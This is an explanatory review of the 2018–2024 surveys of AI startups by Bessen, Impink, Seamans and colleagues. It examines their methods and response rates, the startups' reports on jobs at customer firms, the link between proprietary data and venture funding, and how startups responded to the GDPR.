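# The AI startup surveys of Bessen, Impink, Reichensperger and Seamans: jobs, data and the GDPR

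## Who was surveyed, and how?

In 2018, four researchers began sending a series of questionnaires to founders and executives of startups that build and sell artificial-intelligence products. James Bessen, an economist, and Lydia Reichensperger worked at Boston University School of Law's Technology & Policy Research Initiative. Robert Seamans and Stephen Michael Impink were at New York University's Stern School of Business, and Impink later moved to HEC Paris. The questions cover what the startups sell and to whom, which data they train their models on, what happens to jobs at the firms that buy their products, and how European data protection law affects their business. The Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation paid for the first round.

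When the project started, much of the debate about AI and work centered on an estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation within a decade or so. Their estimate started from the judgments of a small panel of machine-learning experts about which of 70 occupations were completely automatable in 2013. In *The Business of AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2018) objected that such a figure measures technical feasibility but leaves out the difficulty of turning a technique into a product and getting customers to adopt it. They proposed to look instead at companies already selling AI, reasoning that if nearly half of all jobs were soon to be at risk, some jobs at those companies' customers should be at risk already. This reasoning holds only to the extent that early AI products resemble later ones, and these startups were selling theirs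 in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

Bessen and Seamans (2018) noted in *Proposal for Paper on Startups’ Use of Data for Artificial Intelligence* that nobody had surveyed firms about how they collect the data that AI needs, although many of the firms were startups and might not have enough.

### Training data and the GDPR

An AI startup here means a young company that develops and sells AI products, such as a program that hospitals use to read scans. The term doesn't cover young companies that only buy AI products, such as a new clinic that uses the program.

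Engineers build most such products by training a model instead of writing out the program's rules. They run the model on examples with known answers, called training data, measure the error, and use an algorithm to adjust the model's numbers until the error shrinks. A program that sorts invoices needs many invoices that people have already sorted, and when suppliers change their layouts, the company has to retrain the model on newer invoices (a model refresh).

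Large technology firms gather data from the users of their own platforms. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* that startups have no such platforms, and that without data they can't launch a first product or improve it. Startups still need their own data when they use large language models. In *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service*, Impink, Sako and Seamans (2024) describe startups that take a model someone else has trained on public text and then need data to adapt it to a particular use.

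Much of this data describes people, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to it. Since May 2018, this EU regulation has applied to the processing of personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It also binds companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so a startup in Toronto can fall under it.

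Under the GDPR, any organisation that processes personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is the best known of the six. The other five are: a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the organisation's own legitimate interests where the person's rights do not outweigh them. The organisation must specify a purpose when it collects the data and may not later use them for an incompatible one. It must also limit itself to the data that the purpose requires, a rule called data minimisation. Both rules are awkward for machine learning because developers often find out which data are useful only by trying them. The rules also matter for startups that work with their customers' records. A startup that handles the records only on the customer's instructions has narrower duties than one that reuses them for its own purposes, such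 as improving its product for everyone.

The GDPR lets individuals, within limits, see the data an organisation holds about them, correct them, have them erased and take them to another provider. The Regulatory Review's *GDPR and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes Joel Thayer and Bijan Madhani's argument that four rights may hinder AI development: the rights to erasure, to data portability and to an explanation, and the right against automated decision-making. For the most serious breaches, regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the maximum is €20 million, roughly five times what the average respondent in the main sample of the 2018 survey had raised from investors.

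### The first survey

The survey ran from 9 May to September 2018. Bessen and colleagues emailed a link to an online form with 22 questions, which they had tested on academics and in interviews with about half a dozen firms. Most of the addresses came from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding. They selected firms whose description contained "artificial intelligence" and that had raised some money and were still in business in 2015. That gave 1,246 firms, of which 103 (8.3%) replied.

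They added alumni of the Creative Destruction Lab, a startup incubator based in Toronto, and a list of machine-learning companies compiled by the researchers Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel. O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher, also ran a notice with a link in its AI newsletter. These sources brought the total to 179 completed responses, of which 76 (42%) came from outside the Crunchbase sample. The newsletter's response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many eligible readers saw the notice.

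Most of the responding companies had 50 employees or fewer, and close to 40% had ten or fewer. Two-thirds were shipping a product, 22% were in beta testing, and 10% had not yet reached beta testing. Over half were in the United States and Canada.

Not every firm answered every question. For example, 72 firms reported using neural networks, and they make up 76% of the firms that reported on their algorithms, so about 95 firms answered that question. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

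Bessen and Seamans already had about 100 replies by 25 May, the day the GDPR began to apply. A large part of the first sample was therefore made up of people who answered the data protection questions before the law took effect or just after.

### Later rounds and the papers that use them

The team repeated the survey, but its papers do not match the rounds one to one. For the study of data and growth, Bessen and colleagues used 325 replies from 2,517 firms, gathered over fifteen months, but they give no calendar dates. The pool very probably includes the 2018 round, since part of the analysis covers "Survey 2 only" and *Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021) calls the survey of early 2021 the third. If the fifteen months began in May 2018, they ended in August 2019. The paper's main test treats money that startups raised from January 2019 onwards as funding that came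 after the survey, so it would include any money raised while the survey was still running.

The response rate of 13% in that study is higher than the 8.3% of 2018, but some of the improvement may come from how the rate was calculated. The 325 replies come from all the sources together, while the paper's own comparison lists the 2,517 firms as the Crunchbase sample. Calculated the same way, the first round's rate would have been 14%. The usable sample is also well below 325, since 271 firms answered the question about proprietary data and Crunchbase had funding information for only 159 of them.

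Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, report on the third round, which ran from January to March 2021. They contacted 3,790 firms and received 225 replies, a rate of 6%. The firms that replied were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, although almost half had fewer than eleven. Nearly 80% of the replies came from the United States, Canada and Europe. Impink (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, gives a larger total of 376 replies from 4,593 firms but doesn't say which rounds it covers. Mari Sako of the University of Oxford joined Impink and Seamans for the sixth round, in 2024, and they added questions on whether customers can tailor a product with their own data and whether the startup may reuse customers' data.

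| Fieldwork | Firms contacted | Replies | Response rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2018 (first round) | 1,246 from Crunchbase, plus other sources | 103 from Crunchbase, 179 in all | 8.3% (Crunchbase only) | Bessen and colleagues, *The Business of AI Startups* |
| Fifteen months, probably the first two rounds | 2,517 | 325 | 13% | Bessen and colleagues, *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* |
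| January–March 2021 (third round) | 3,790 | 225 | 6% | Bessen and colleagues, *Ethical AI Development* |
| Rounds not stated | 4,593 | 376 | 8% | Impink |
| 2024 (sixth round) | No figure in the text | No figure in the text | No figure in the text | Impink and colleagues |

*GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, dates from April 2020, so its survey answers must come from before the third round. The study of data and growth passed peer review and appeared in the journal *Research Policy* in 2022.

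*The Business of AI Startups* came out as a Boston University working paper in November 2018, and the authors revised it in 2023 under the same title and series number. In March 2026 it became a chapter in a book edited by Felipe Csaszar and Nan Jia and published by Edward Elgar, and by then it covered several years of the survey. Percentages can differ between versions, so it helps to check which one a figure comes from. For instance, the share of startups that train on their customers' data is 80% in the 2018 paper and 83% in the results that Impink and colleagues cite from the 2023 revision.

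### Limits of the design

A response rate of 6% or 8% biases a survey's results only if the firms that answer differ from those that don't in what the survey measures. Statisticians call this non-response bias. To check for it, Bessen and colleagues compared the Crunchbase firms that had replied in 2018 with those that had not, on number of employees, founding year, funding rounds, number of investors and money raised. None of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

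This provides some reassurance, but it is limited. The respondents were smaller than the other firms, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). They had also raised $4.2 million on average, against $10.5 million for the others. Funding varies so much between startups that, with only 103 respondents, even a gap of this size can fail a significance test. The comparison also leaves out the 76 firms from other sources. More importantly, it covers only what Crunchbase records. A company whose software replaces call-centre staff may be as old and well funded as one whose software helps lawyers, but less willing to fill in a questionnaire about jobs. The later papers add statistical corrections for non-response, but these also have difficulty accounting for differences that Crunchbase does not record.

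Geography is also a weak point. The 2018 sample contained 26 Chinese firms, and none of them replied. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that Crunchbase covers China and other emerging markets thinly, so even the 26 understate China's share of AI startups. Response rates also varied by country. The appendix lists seven countries by name, and 66 of the 1,025 firms there replied (6%), compared with 36 of the 218 firms elsewhere (17%). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in ten thousand samples. This is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that response did not depend on country, which they drew from a chi-squared test, a standard check on whether two characteristics are related. A mixed group of smaller markets therefore makes up a larger share of the respondents than of the firms contacted.

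The data are also cross-sectional, meaning that they cover each firm at only one point in time. They can show a correlation, for example that startups with European customers protect data more heavily, but they are much less able to show which caused which, or whether a third factor caused both. Following the same firms over several years would help, but the published analyses do not do so.

Founders and chief technology officers can report reliably on their own algorithms, data sources and contracts, but they know about their customers' workforces only second-hand. The 2018 paper describes some of the answers as what firms "expect" their products to do to jobs. Nobody asked the customers or checked the answers against payrolls.

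Executives also have a reason to play down job losses, so Bessen and colleagues avoided asking directly whether a product puts jobs at risk. Instead, they asked respondents to rate a list of benefits that might lead a customer to buy, including lower labour costs, and to say which occupational groups gain or lose jobs at customer firms. An executive unwilling to say that the product eliminates jobs may well say that it reduces clerical work. The method is sensible, and many respondents did report losses. However, respondents may not know how the product affects jobs, and executives asked why customers buy will tend to repeat what they tell customers. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have given more favourable answers because they were aware of the publicity about AI and jobs.

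## What did the startups say their products do to customers' jobs?

A typical AI startup of 2018 used neural networks to analyse text and sold the result as a cloud service. Bessen and colleagues found that 97% of the firms offered their product over the cloud, although a third would also install it on a customer's own machines. Text analysis was the most common function, at 62% of firms, followed by text classification and decision management (software that makes or recommends routine business decisions) at 56% each, and image and video recognition at 45%. Most firms wrote this software themselves. For text analysis, 87 firms had built their own and 33 had bought it from a vendor such as Google or Amazon. Speech recognition and translation were the only functions that more firms bought than built.

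Mid-sized companies, those with 51 to 1,000 employees, made up 46% of the startups' customers, while companies of that size account for 26% of US employment. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of customers worldwide and the second is a share of American employees. Bessen and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: large companies can afford to develop their own AI applications, while mid-sized ones have to buy from suppliers that spread the cost over many customers.

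The users in those companies were mainly office workers. Among startups that sold to businesses, 70% named professionals as users, 55% managers and 41% sales and marketing staff. Fewer named clerical, manual or service workers. Only 10% of the startups said users needed expert coding or data skills, and 86% said training took a week or less.

### Enhancing work or replacing it

Two of the customer benefits listed in the survey concerned labour. Of the startups, 54% strongly agreed that their product automates routine tasks, 50% strongly agreed that it reduces labour costs, and 55% strongly agreed with at least one of the two.

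The most frequent answers were about making predictions or decisions, managing and understanding data, and creating new or improved products, rather than about labour. Bessen and colleagues classed every item on the list as enhancing human capabilities, except the two labour items and one on other product costs. They found that 98% of firms strongly agreed with at least one enhancing benefit, and concluded that AI is much more about enhancing people's capabilities than replacing people.

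The gap between 98% and 55% overstates the difference, because the 98% includes every firm that strongly agreed with any item on the longer list, while the 55% is based on only two items. Mostly the same firms agreed with those two, since 49% of firms must have agreed with both (54 + 50 − 55).

The more benefits a survey lists, the more likely a firm is to agree with at least one. Suppose a survey lists five unrelated benefits and 54% of firms strongly agree with each, the same share as for automating routine tasks. About 2% of firms (0.46 to the fifth power) would strongly agree with none of the five, so 98% would strongly agree with at least one. Real answers are not independent, but the example shows that the combined share can reach 98% even if no single benefit is more popular than automation. Comparing the benefits one at a time is fairer. The three leading benefits still come out ahead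 of automation and labour savings, so part of the contrast is real.

The classification of the benefits is also debatable. "Making predictions or decisions" counts as enhancing, but a program that decides which loan applications to approve may do work that a loan officer used to do. Whether it helps or replaces the officer depends on what the bank does after adopting it.

Since 98% of the startups claimed enhancement and 55% claimed replacement, at least 53% must have claimed both benefits. At most 45% claimed only enhancement, and at most 2% claimed only replacement.

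The universities left out much of this when they presented the results to the public. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2018), in *The Business of Artificial Intelligence Startups*, a summary on their research group's website, compared the 98% with the 50% for labour costs alone and called rumours of an AI job takeover "greatly exaggerated". But they added that many people would have to change occupation and learn new skills. NYU Stern's *Is the Human Workforce Doomed with the Rise of AI?* reported that 98% of respondents agreed that AI products enhanced human capabilities "instead of eliminating them", although respondents to the survey could claim both effects and most did.

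Of the startups that sold to agriculture, manufacturing, utilities or transport, 74% strongly agreed that their product automates routine tasks or cuts labour costs, compared with 46% of those that sold only to other sectors, such as finance and retail. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits the long history of automation in factories and warehouses.

### Jobs created and eliminated

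Of the startups that answered the question about jobs at customer firms, 46% said their product both creates and eliminates jobs, 26% said it only creates them, and 28% said it only eliminates them. So 72% reported some job creation and 74% reported some job elimination. The three groups add up to 100%, so none of these startups reported that their product had no effect on jobs. Startups that saw no effect probably skipped the question.

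These percentages are shares of startups, not of jobs. A startup would answer "both" whether its product led a customer to cut 200 clerks and hire two managers or to cut two clerks and hire 200 salespeople. The similar figures of 72% and 74% are therefore compatible with a large net loss of jobs, a large net gain or almost no change. These answers don't fully support Bessen and colleagues' statement that AI appears, for these customers, to be less about eliminating labour overall than about shifting work between occupations.

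The answers are more informative about which occupations gain and which lose. The startups more often reported gains for professionals, managers, and sales and marketing staff, and losses for manual, clerical and frontline service workers. If executives exaggerated the gains and played down the losses equally for every group, they would still rank the groups in the right order. But they have some reason to favour some groups over others, which would make the ranking less reliable. Professionals and managers use the product, so a startup hears more from them and has more to gain from promising that their departments will grow.

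A single product can reduce a customer's need for some workers and increase its need for others. While testing the questionnaire, Bessen and colleagues interviewed a company whose software pulled potential buyers' contact details out of text files. It replaced work that the customer's clerical staff had done by hand. But it also found prospects much faster, so the customer needed more sales and marketing people to follow them up. Bessen and colleagues see the same pattern in the spread of office computers, during which clerical jobs shrank while professional and managerial jobs grew in the same industries.

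Automation can even add jobs in the line of work it automates. If a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit by 30%, the price usually falls and people buy more. If output grows by more than about 43% (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43), the industry employs more people than before. The textile industry grew this way in the nineteenth century. US banks also employed more tellers after cash machines took over part of the tellers' work. If demand responds less to price, the same machine reduces employment.

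A survey about customers can capture only part of this process. A company that buys the contact-finding software may win its extra sales from competitors, which then need fewer salespeople. The startup would report job creation at its customer, but the survey would not record the jobs lost at the competitors.

### The reply to Frey and Osborne

Bessen and colleagues used these results to challenge the estimate in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) that 47% of US employment in 2010 was in occupations with a more than 70% probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne started with judgments about the 70 occupations they felt surest about, and counted an occupation as automatable only if a machine could do all of its tasks. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using nine ratings from a US government database of occupations, such as manual dexterity,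 originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable.

Bessen and colleagues write that their survey clearly shows AI products were not causing the substantial job losses they would have expected if the estimate were right. But the survey did not count jobs, so it can't rule out substantial losses. Of the startups that answered the question, 74% reported some losses.

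Timing is another difficulty. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They put the horizon at "perhaps a decade or two", or somewhere between 2023 and 2033, and listed wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors that could slow adoption. Few job losses by 2018 would be consistent with this. But they also wrote that computers were likely to take over the high-probability occupations relatively soon, which invited the stronger reading.

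In 2018, startups could sell only what the techniques of the time could do, which for most of these firms meant finding, sorting and scoring information. Their customers had had little time to reorganise their work around the products, and companies often cut or add jobs only after reorganising. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may differ in the more distant future, and that large firms' AI may affect jobs differently from that of startups.

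Their broader point, that a job does not disappear just because a machine could do it, is well supported, but the best evidence comes from outside the survey. They note that five years after the 2013 exercise, none of the occupations that experts had labelled completely automatable had become even mostly automated. Developers working on accountancy, for example, were automating separate tasks, not the accountant's whole job. Bessen had earlier found that automation eliminated only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, that of elevator operator. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that their method leaves out cases where a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others.

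On the question of which workers are most exposed, the two studies largely agree.

| Occupational group | Jobs at customers, according to the startups (Bessen and colleagues) | Risk of automation (Frey and Osborne) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | More often gain | Mostly low |
| Managers | More often gain | Mostly low |
| Sales and marketing | More often gain | Mixed; high for cashiers and telemarketers |
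| Clerical and administrative | More often lose | Mostly high |
| Manual | More often lose | High in production and transport, medium in repair |
| Frontline service | More often lose | High for a substantial share |

The survey's findings conflict more with the views of writers such as Richard and Daniel Susskind, who expected technology to make the professions decline. Later evidence on what AI startups build is less clear. *Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match the products of startups backed by the US investor Y Combinator with descriptions of occupations. General office clerks matched the most products, but data scientists, marketing specialists and managers of computer systems were also near the top. The measure does not distinguish between products that help these workers and products that replace them.

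### The 2026 chapter and later employment data

The March 2026 book chapter makes a more modest claim about labour than the 2018 paper. Its abstract offers initial evidence of the products' "perceived impact" on customers' tasks and industries, and suggests that the products both reduce labour costs and augment human capabilities. This is closer to the startups' answers in 2018, when most said their products did both.

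Employment data from 2025 and 2026 show losses for some groups but no general collapse in jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide displacement in US payroll records up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks, although the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

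Danish data come closest to what the 2018 survey asked about, because they follow the companies that use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind that trend than employment at firms that had not adopted it. The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. These firms employ too few people for the change to show up in Denmark's total employment.

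## What data do AI startups rely on, and does owning it help them raise money?

AI startups mostly work with other people's data. In the first survey, Bessen and colleagues found that 80% of the startups used customer data, which can include records about the customers' own customers. 63% used third-party data, such as government statistics, text scraped from the internet and public benchmark collections. About half (51%) used proprietary data, meaning data that the startup itself held, but only 6% used proprietary data alone. The first three shares add up to 194%, so the average startup used about two of these sources. The 51% figure conflicts with the website summary, in which Bessen and colleagues wrote that most of the startups "do not rely on their own data".

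About three-quarters of the startups retrained their models at least once a month, so they needed a steady supply of data. Customers can provide it, but often with restrictions. Bessen and colleagues found that 83% of the startups used contracts that specify how the data may be used. Of those that used customer data, 52% kept the right to reuse it. For example, a startup with this right that sorts invoices for one retailer can use the data to improve the product it sells to the next. Without the right, it may have to start over with each customer's data.

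### Barriers to entry

Economists disagree about whether the data held by large technology companies keep newcomers out. Some argue that Google's vast store of search data makes it hard for a new search engine to compete. Others reply that additional data become less useful as a company collects more. Bessen and colleagues cite a study of Amazon in which tracking more products no longer significantly improved the company's predictions after a certain point.

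Bessen and colleagues concluded from their survey that data, hardware and software were not barriers to entry in many markets. Most startups could get data from customers or third parties. Selling over the cloud let startups rent computing power instead of buying it, and they could write their own software with the help of free tools such as TensorFlow, an open-source machine-learning library. Bessen and colleagues accepted that data might be a barrier in markets such as search, which need large and diverse datasets.

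The survey reached only companies that had already entered the market, so it would have missed founders who gave up for lack of data. It shows that many startups managed to enter, but not how many others tried and failed.

Bessen and colleagues suspected barriers to startups in three industries: consumer packaged goods, transport and logistics, and high tech and telecommunications. They reasoned that without barriers, startups and large companies would spread their AI spending across industries in similar proportions. So they compared each industry's share of the money raised by startups in their sample with its share of all AI investment, which they estimated from a McKinsey Global Institute survey of managers. The three industries had a much smaller share of the startups' funding than of all AI investment. For transport, they pointed to the large investments that self-driving cars require.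 For high tech, they suggested network effects and large companies' ownership of intellectual property.

This comparison is rough because the McKinsey figures measured how widely companies had adopted AI, not how much they had spent on it. Startup funding is also so uneven that one very large investment could noticeably change an industry's share.

### The study of data and funding

If two startups train similar algorithms on the same public data, they will probably build similar products. A startup with data that nobody else can use should have a product that is harder to copy, so investors should value the startup more. In *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, Bessen and colleagues tested whether startups with proprietary data went on to raise more venture capital.

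Respondents could select more than one type of data that their startup's product relied on. Of all respondents, 79% selected customer data and 56% selected proprietary data. These figures include the 41% of respondents who selected both. Another 15% selected proprietary data but not customer data, though some of them may also have used public data.

Of the 44% of startups without proprietary data, most (38% of all startups) used customer data, and only about 6% of all startups had neither. The study therefore mostly compares startups that had their own data with startups that trained on their customers' data, and it includes very few that relied on public data alone.

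Bessen and colleagues measured the outcome as the logarithm of the money each startup raised between 1 January 2019 and 31 May 2020, according to Crunchbase. Their regression adjusted for the startup's age, its earlier funding and whether it was based in San Francisco. They also used two statistical methods to make the comparison fairer.

The first, the Heckman correction, deals with non-response. Bessen and colleagues estimated how likely each firm they had contacted was to reply, based on whether it had fewer than 11 employees and whether it was in California or New York. From this they calculated each respondent's inverse Mills ratio, which is higher for firms that were less likely to reply, and added it to the funding regression. If firms that were unlikely to reply also tend to raise unusually large or small sums, the ratio should account for the difference. The method works best when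 it uses a factor that affects whether a firm replies but not how much it raises, and size and location probably affect both.

The correction barely changed the main coefficient here, which was 2.657 with it and 2.656 without it. A contradiction in the 2021 working paper therefore matters little. In the paper's text, California firms are under-represented among respondents and New York firms are over-represented, but in its summary table the reverse is true. California firms made up 33% of respondents and 24% of the firms contacted, while New York firms made up 3% of respondents and 7% of the firms contacted.

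The second method, coarsened exact matching, makes the groups of startups with and without proprietary data more alike. Bessen and colleagues had both survey answers and funding data for 159 startups, which they sorted into broad classes by age, number of employees and region. They kept only the classes that contained startups both with and without proprietary data, which left 150 firms. The two groups may still differ in characteristics that nobody recorded, such as the founders' reputation.

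| Startups with proprietary data, compared with those without | Firms in the regression | Coefficient on log funding | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 2.66 | 1.02 |
| Also use customer data | 150 | 1.91 | 1.10 |
| Do not use customer data | 150 | 4.82 | 1.68 |
| Owning data is a major advantage in their market | 61 | 4.53 | 1.93 |
| Owning data is not a major advantage in their market | 59 | −0.34 | 1.46 |

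The coefficient for startups that combined proprietary and customer data is only weakly significant. The largest coefficient, 4.82, is based on roughly 22 startups (15% of 150), so its exact size is unreliable.

The last two rows come from 120 matched firms that answered a question about how strong an advantage owning data gives in their market. Proprietary data was associated with more funding only among firms that called the advantage major. The hypothesis predicts this, but founders whose data had impressed investors may also have been more inclined to call data a major advantage. The value of data also varied in Jang and Jang's case studies in *How Does AI Data Shape the Competitive Advantage of Artificial Intelligence Startups?* (2026), where its strategic effect depended on how specific an audience the startup used it for.

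### How to read the coefficients

Many of the startups raised nothing, so the coefficient of 2.66 doesn't mean that funding was about 14 times as high (e to the power 2.66), as it normally would with a logarithm. Zero has no logarithm, but the lowest value in the data is 0, so Bessen and colleagues evidently gave these firms a value of 0, probably by adding one dollar before taking the logarithm. The average value is only 4.33, whereas the logarithm of $1 million is 13.8.

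Suppose every startup that raises money gets $3 million, which has a logarithm of 14.9. An average of 4.33 then means that about 29% of startups raised money. If 37% of the startups with proprietary data raise money and 19% of those without it do, the average logarithms are 5.51 and 2.83. The difference is 2.68, almost exactly the published coefficient, even though successful startups in both groups raise the same amount.

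If startups with and without proprietary data were equally likely to raise money, the coefficient would imply that, among those that raised any, startups with proprietary data raised nearly 10,000 times as much as the others. So the result must largely reflect whether a startup raised anything at all.

The apparent multiple also depends on the unit of money. If the same funding were measured in thousands of dollars, the logarithm of each $3 million investment would be 8.0. The difference between the groups would then fall to 1.44, and the apparent multiple would be about four instead of 14.

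Under the assumptions of the example, the coefficient corresponds to a gap of about 18 percentage points in the chance of raising money, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 31 points.

Bessen and colleagues also used a yes-or-no outcome, whether a startup's funding grew faster from 2019 onwards than before. Startups with proprietary data were 23 percentage points more likely to have such an increase, or 25 points with all the controls. The gap is large, since only 22% of respondents had one. This outcome is easier to interpret than the logarithm, but the two have a correlation of 0.87, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

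Both outcomes cover only 17 months. A startup that raised a large sum in late 2018 might not need more money before June 2020, and it would count the same as one that investors had turned down. Profitable startups that needed no investors would also count as having raised nothing. Raising money in this period is therefore an imperfect measure of the growth that the paper's title refers to.

### Other explanations for the link

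Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that the causation may be reversed, because well-funded startups can obtain proprietary data more easily. The study adjusts for the amount raised before 2019, but not for everything that made investors willing to provide it. Well-connected founders may find both data and investors more easily, and experienced founders may bring data from an earlier company. Prestigious venture capital firms, accelerator programmes and partnerships with large cloud providers may also help startups get both data and funding.

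A working product could also explain the link between proprietary data and funding. In *The Fundraising of AI Startups*, Zhu and Motohashi (2024) used archived web pages to see which of 396 American AI startups had a prototype before their first major funding round. They found that prototypes helped startups attract potential customers, which signalled to investors that the business could be profitable. A product in use can also generate data that belong to the startup. Startups with a working product might therefore have both more proprietary data and more funding, even if investors paid no attention to the data. The first survey asked whether startups were already shipping a product, but the funding regressions do not adjust for this.

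Based on their results, Bessen and colleagues doubt that rules requiring companies to share data would help AI startups much, because data available to everyone give no startup an advantage and investors may hesitate to fund products that others can copy. This is plausible, but the study provides little evidence for it. Only about 6% of the startups used neither proprietary nor customer data, which is too few to show how startups that depend on public data fare.

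The study also compares startups with one another, while a data-sharing rule would affect all of them at once. If a rule gave every startup access to the same hospital scans, none would gain an advantage over the others, but more of them might be able to build a product. The 2018 paper gives the wide use of third-party data as one reason to think that data did not keep startups out of many markets.

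### Pre-trained models and large suppliers

In their report on the 2024 survey, Impink and colleagues name two ways startups use data when they build on a pre-trained model, such as another company's large language model. One is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of a particular task. The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the user's question.

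With a pre-trained model, a startup that answers questions about insurance policies no longer needs enough text to teach a model English, just the insurer's policies and perhaps some examples of good answers. Impink and colleagues argue that access to data is becoming a more important source of advantage as a result. But pre-trained models also let startups launch a first product with less data, so data could become less of a barrier to entry even as it matters more for standing out from competitors.

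The report's main figures on data come from earlier survey rounds, in which 37% of respondents agreed that training data was the most important factor in their firm's success. The share training on customer data was 83%, compared with 80% in 2018, but the groups of respondents differ, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. Impink and colleagues report that 45% of startups using customer data had contracts specifying its use, compared with 83% of startups in the 2018 paper. These two percentages do not appear to have the same denominator, so they don't show that contracts became less common.

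Impink and colleagues also describe the earlier funding result as a link between customers' proprietary data and venture capital. In the 2021 working paper, however, venture capital was linked to the startups' own data, and using customer data had a weak negative correlation with later funding (−0.16).

In the 2024 survey, startups that let customers tailor a product with their own data were somewhat less likely to keep the right to pool data from different customers (a correlation of −0.17). Impink and colleagues argue that contracts over data are hard to write, partly because nobody can easily tell how much of an improvement came from the customer's data and how much from the startup's algorithm. One solution is for the customer to buy the startup, so that a single company owns both the data and the algorithm. The survey results so far don't support this idea, since neither tailoring nor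 reuse rights correlated significantly with whether startups expected to be acquired.

Buying exclusive data is mainly an option for rich companies. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) report in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that AI labs are running out of public data and turning to proprietary sources, in deals reaching hundreds of millions of dollars.

Startups depend on large technology companies for more than data. Impink (2026), in *The Role of Complementary Technical Asset in Scaling*, used survey answers from 669 AI startups to study their reliance on large suppliers' infrastructure and data-processing systems. Impink found that access to these systems makes it easier to enter the market but does not remove the barriers to growing large. The 2018 paper gave rented computing as a reason hardware did not keep startups out, which can still be true even if renting leaves them dependent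 on a large supplier later.

Startups' relationships with these suppliers also correlated with their access to funding and their plans to sell the company. This gives some support to a possibility Bessen and colleagues had raised, that partnerships with cloud providers partly explain the link between proprietary data and funding.

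## How did the GDPR change what AI startups did?

The first survey was already under way when the GDPR began to apply, so its answers about the law serve mainly as a baseline. Bessen and colleagues found that 22% of the startups thought the GDPR had affected their sales and marketing to countries outside the EU. The share was 27% among startups based in Europe but not in the UK. This measure is narrow because it leaves out sales inside the EU, where the law should matter most. Bessen and colleagues thought that the figures might change and that it was too early to judge the law's effect.

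They also asked how startups and their customers handle proprietary data between them. Most of the roughly 94 firms that answered used contracts, 59% encrypted the data, 55% protected it with passwords, 49% removed information that could identify people and 47% logged who had access. Startups with EU customers were more likely to use every measure on the list than startups without them.

The GDPR may explain some of this difference, but most of these measures protect business data, such as sales figures, as well as personal data. Only removing identifying information is specifically about privacy. Bessen and colleagues mention that European customers may be more sensitive about data. Size could matter too, because startups that sell on several continents are probably larger, and firms with more than ten employees were slightly more likely to use contracts, encryption, passwords and de-identification.

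Because small and large startups differed so little, Bessen and colleagues saw little sign that data protection was a barrier to small firms. But a five-person startup that encrypts its data as carefully as a fifty-person one has to pay for it from a smaller budget.

### The 2020 study

In *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, Bessen and colleagues found that training data and frequent model refreshes were particularly important for startups that use neural networks or ensemble learning. Ensemble methods combine the predictions of many models, as a random forest does with decision trees. Startups that use these methods therefore have more to lose from limits on data. A startup that refreshes its model every month, for example, needs a legal basis for the new personal data it uses each time, and the next refresh can't include records that people have had erased.

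The study also found that firms with customers in Europe were significantly more likely to create a GDPR position or reallocate resources because of the law. The direction of causation is clearer here than in the study of data and funding, because a firm would have little other reason to create a GDPR position, but the size of the effect is much less clear.

According to *GDPR and constraints for AI startups*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank in the US, about 70% of companies in the study had created a new role, 63% had diverted resources and about three-quarters had deleted data. The commentary describes the companies as startups in Europe, but The Regulatory Review describes the study as also covering startups outside Europe.

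These percentages are hard to reconcile with the survey of early 2021. Bessen and colleagues counted a startup in that survey as having GDPR experience if it had done any of the same three things, and only 63% of the 160 startups they analysed met that definition. If three-quarters of all startups had deleted data, at least three-quarters would have had GDPR experience. The two samples may differ, and the higher percentages may also leave out firms that answered "I don't know or N/A" or that the law did not affect. The 2021 figure has a clearer denominator, so it is the better estimate of the share of responding startups that did anything about the GDPR.

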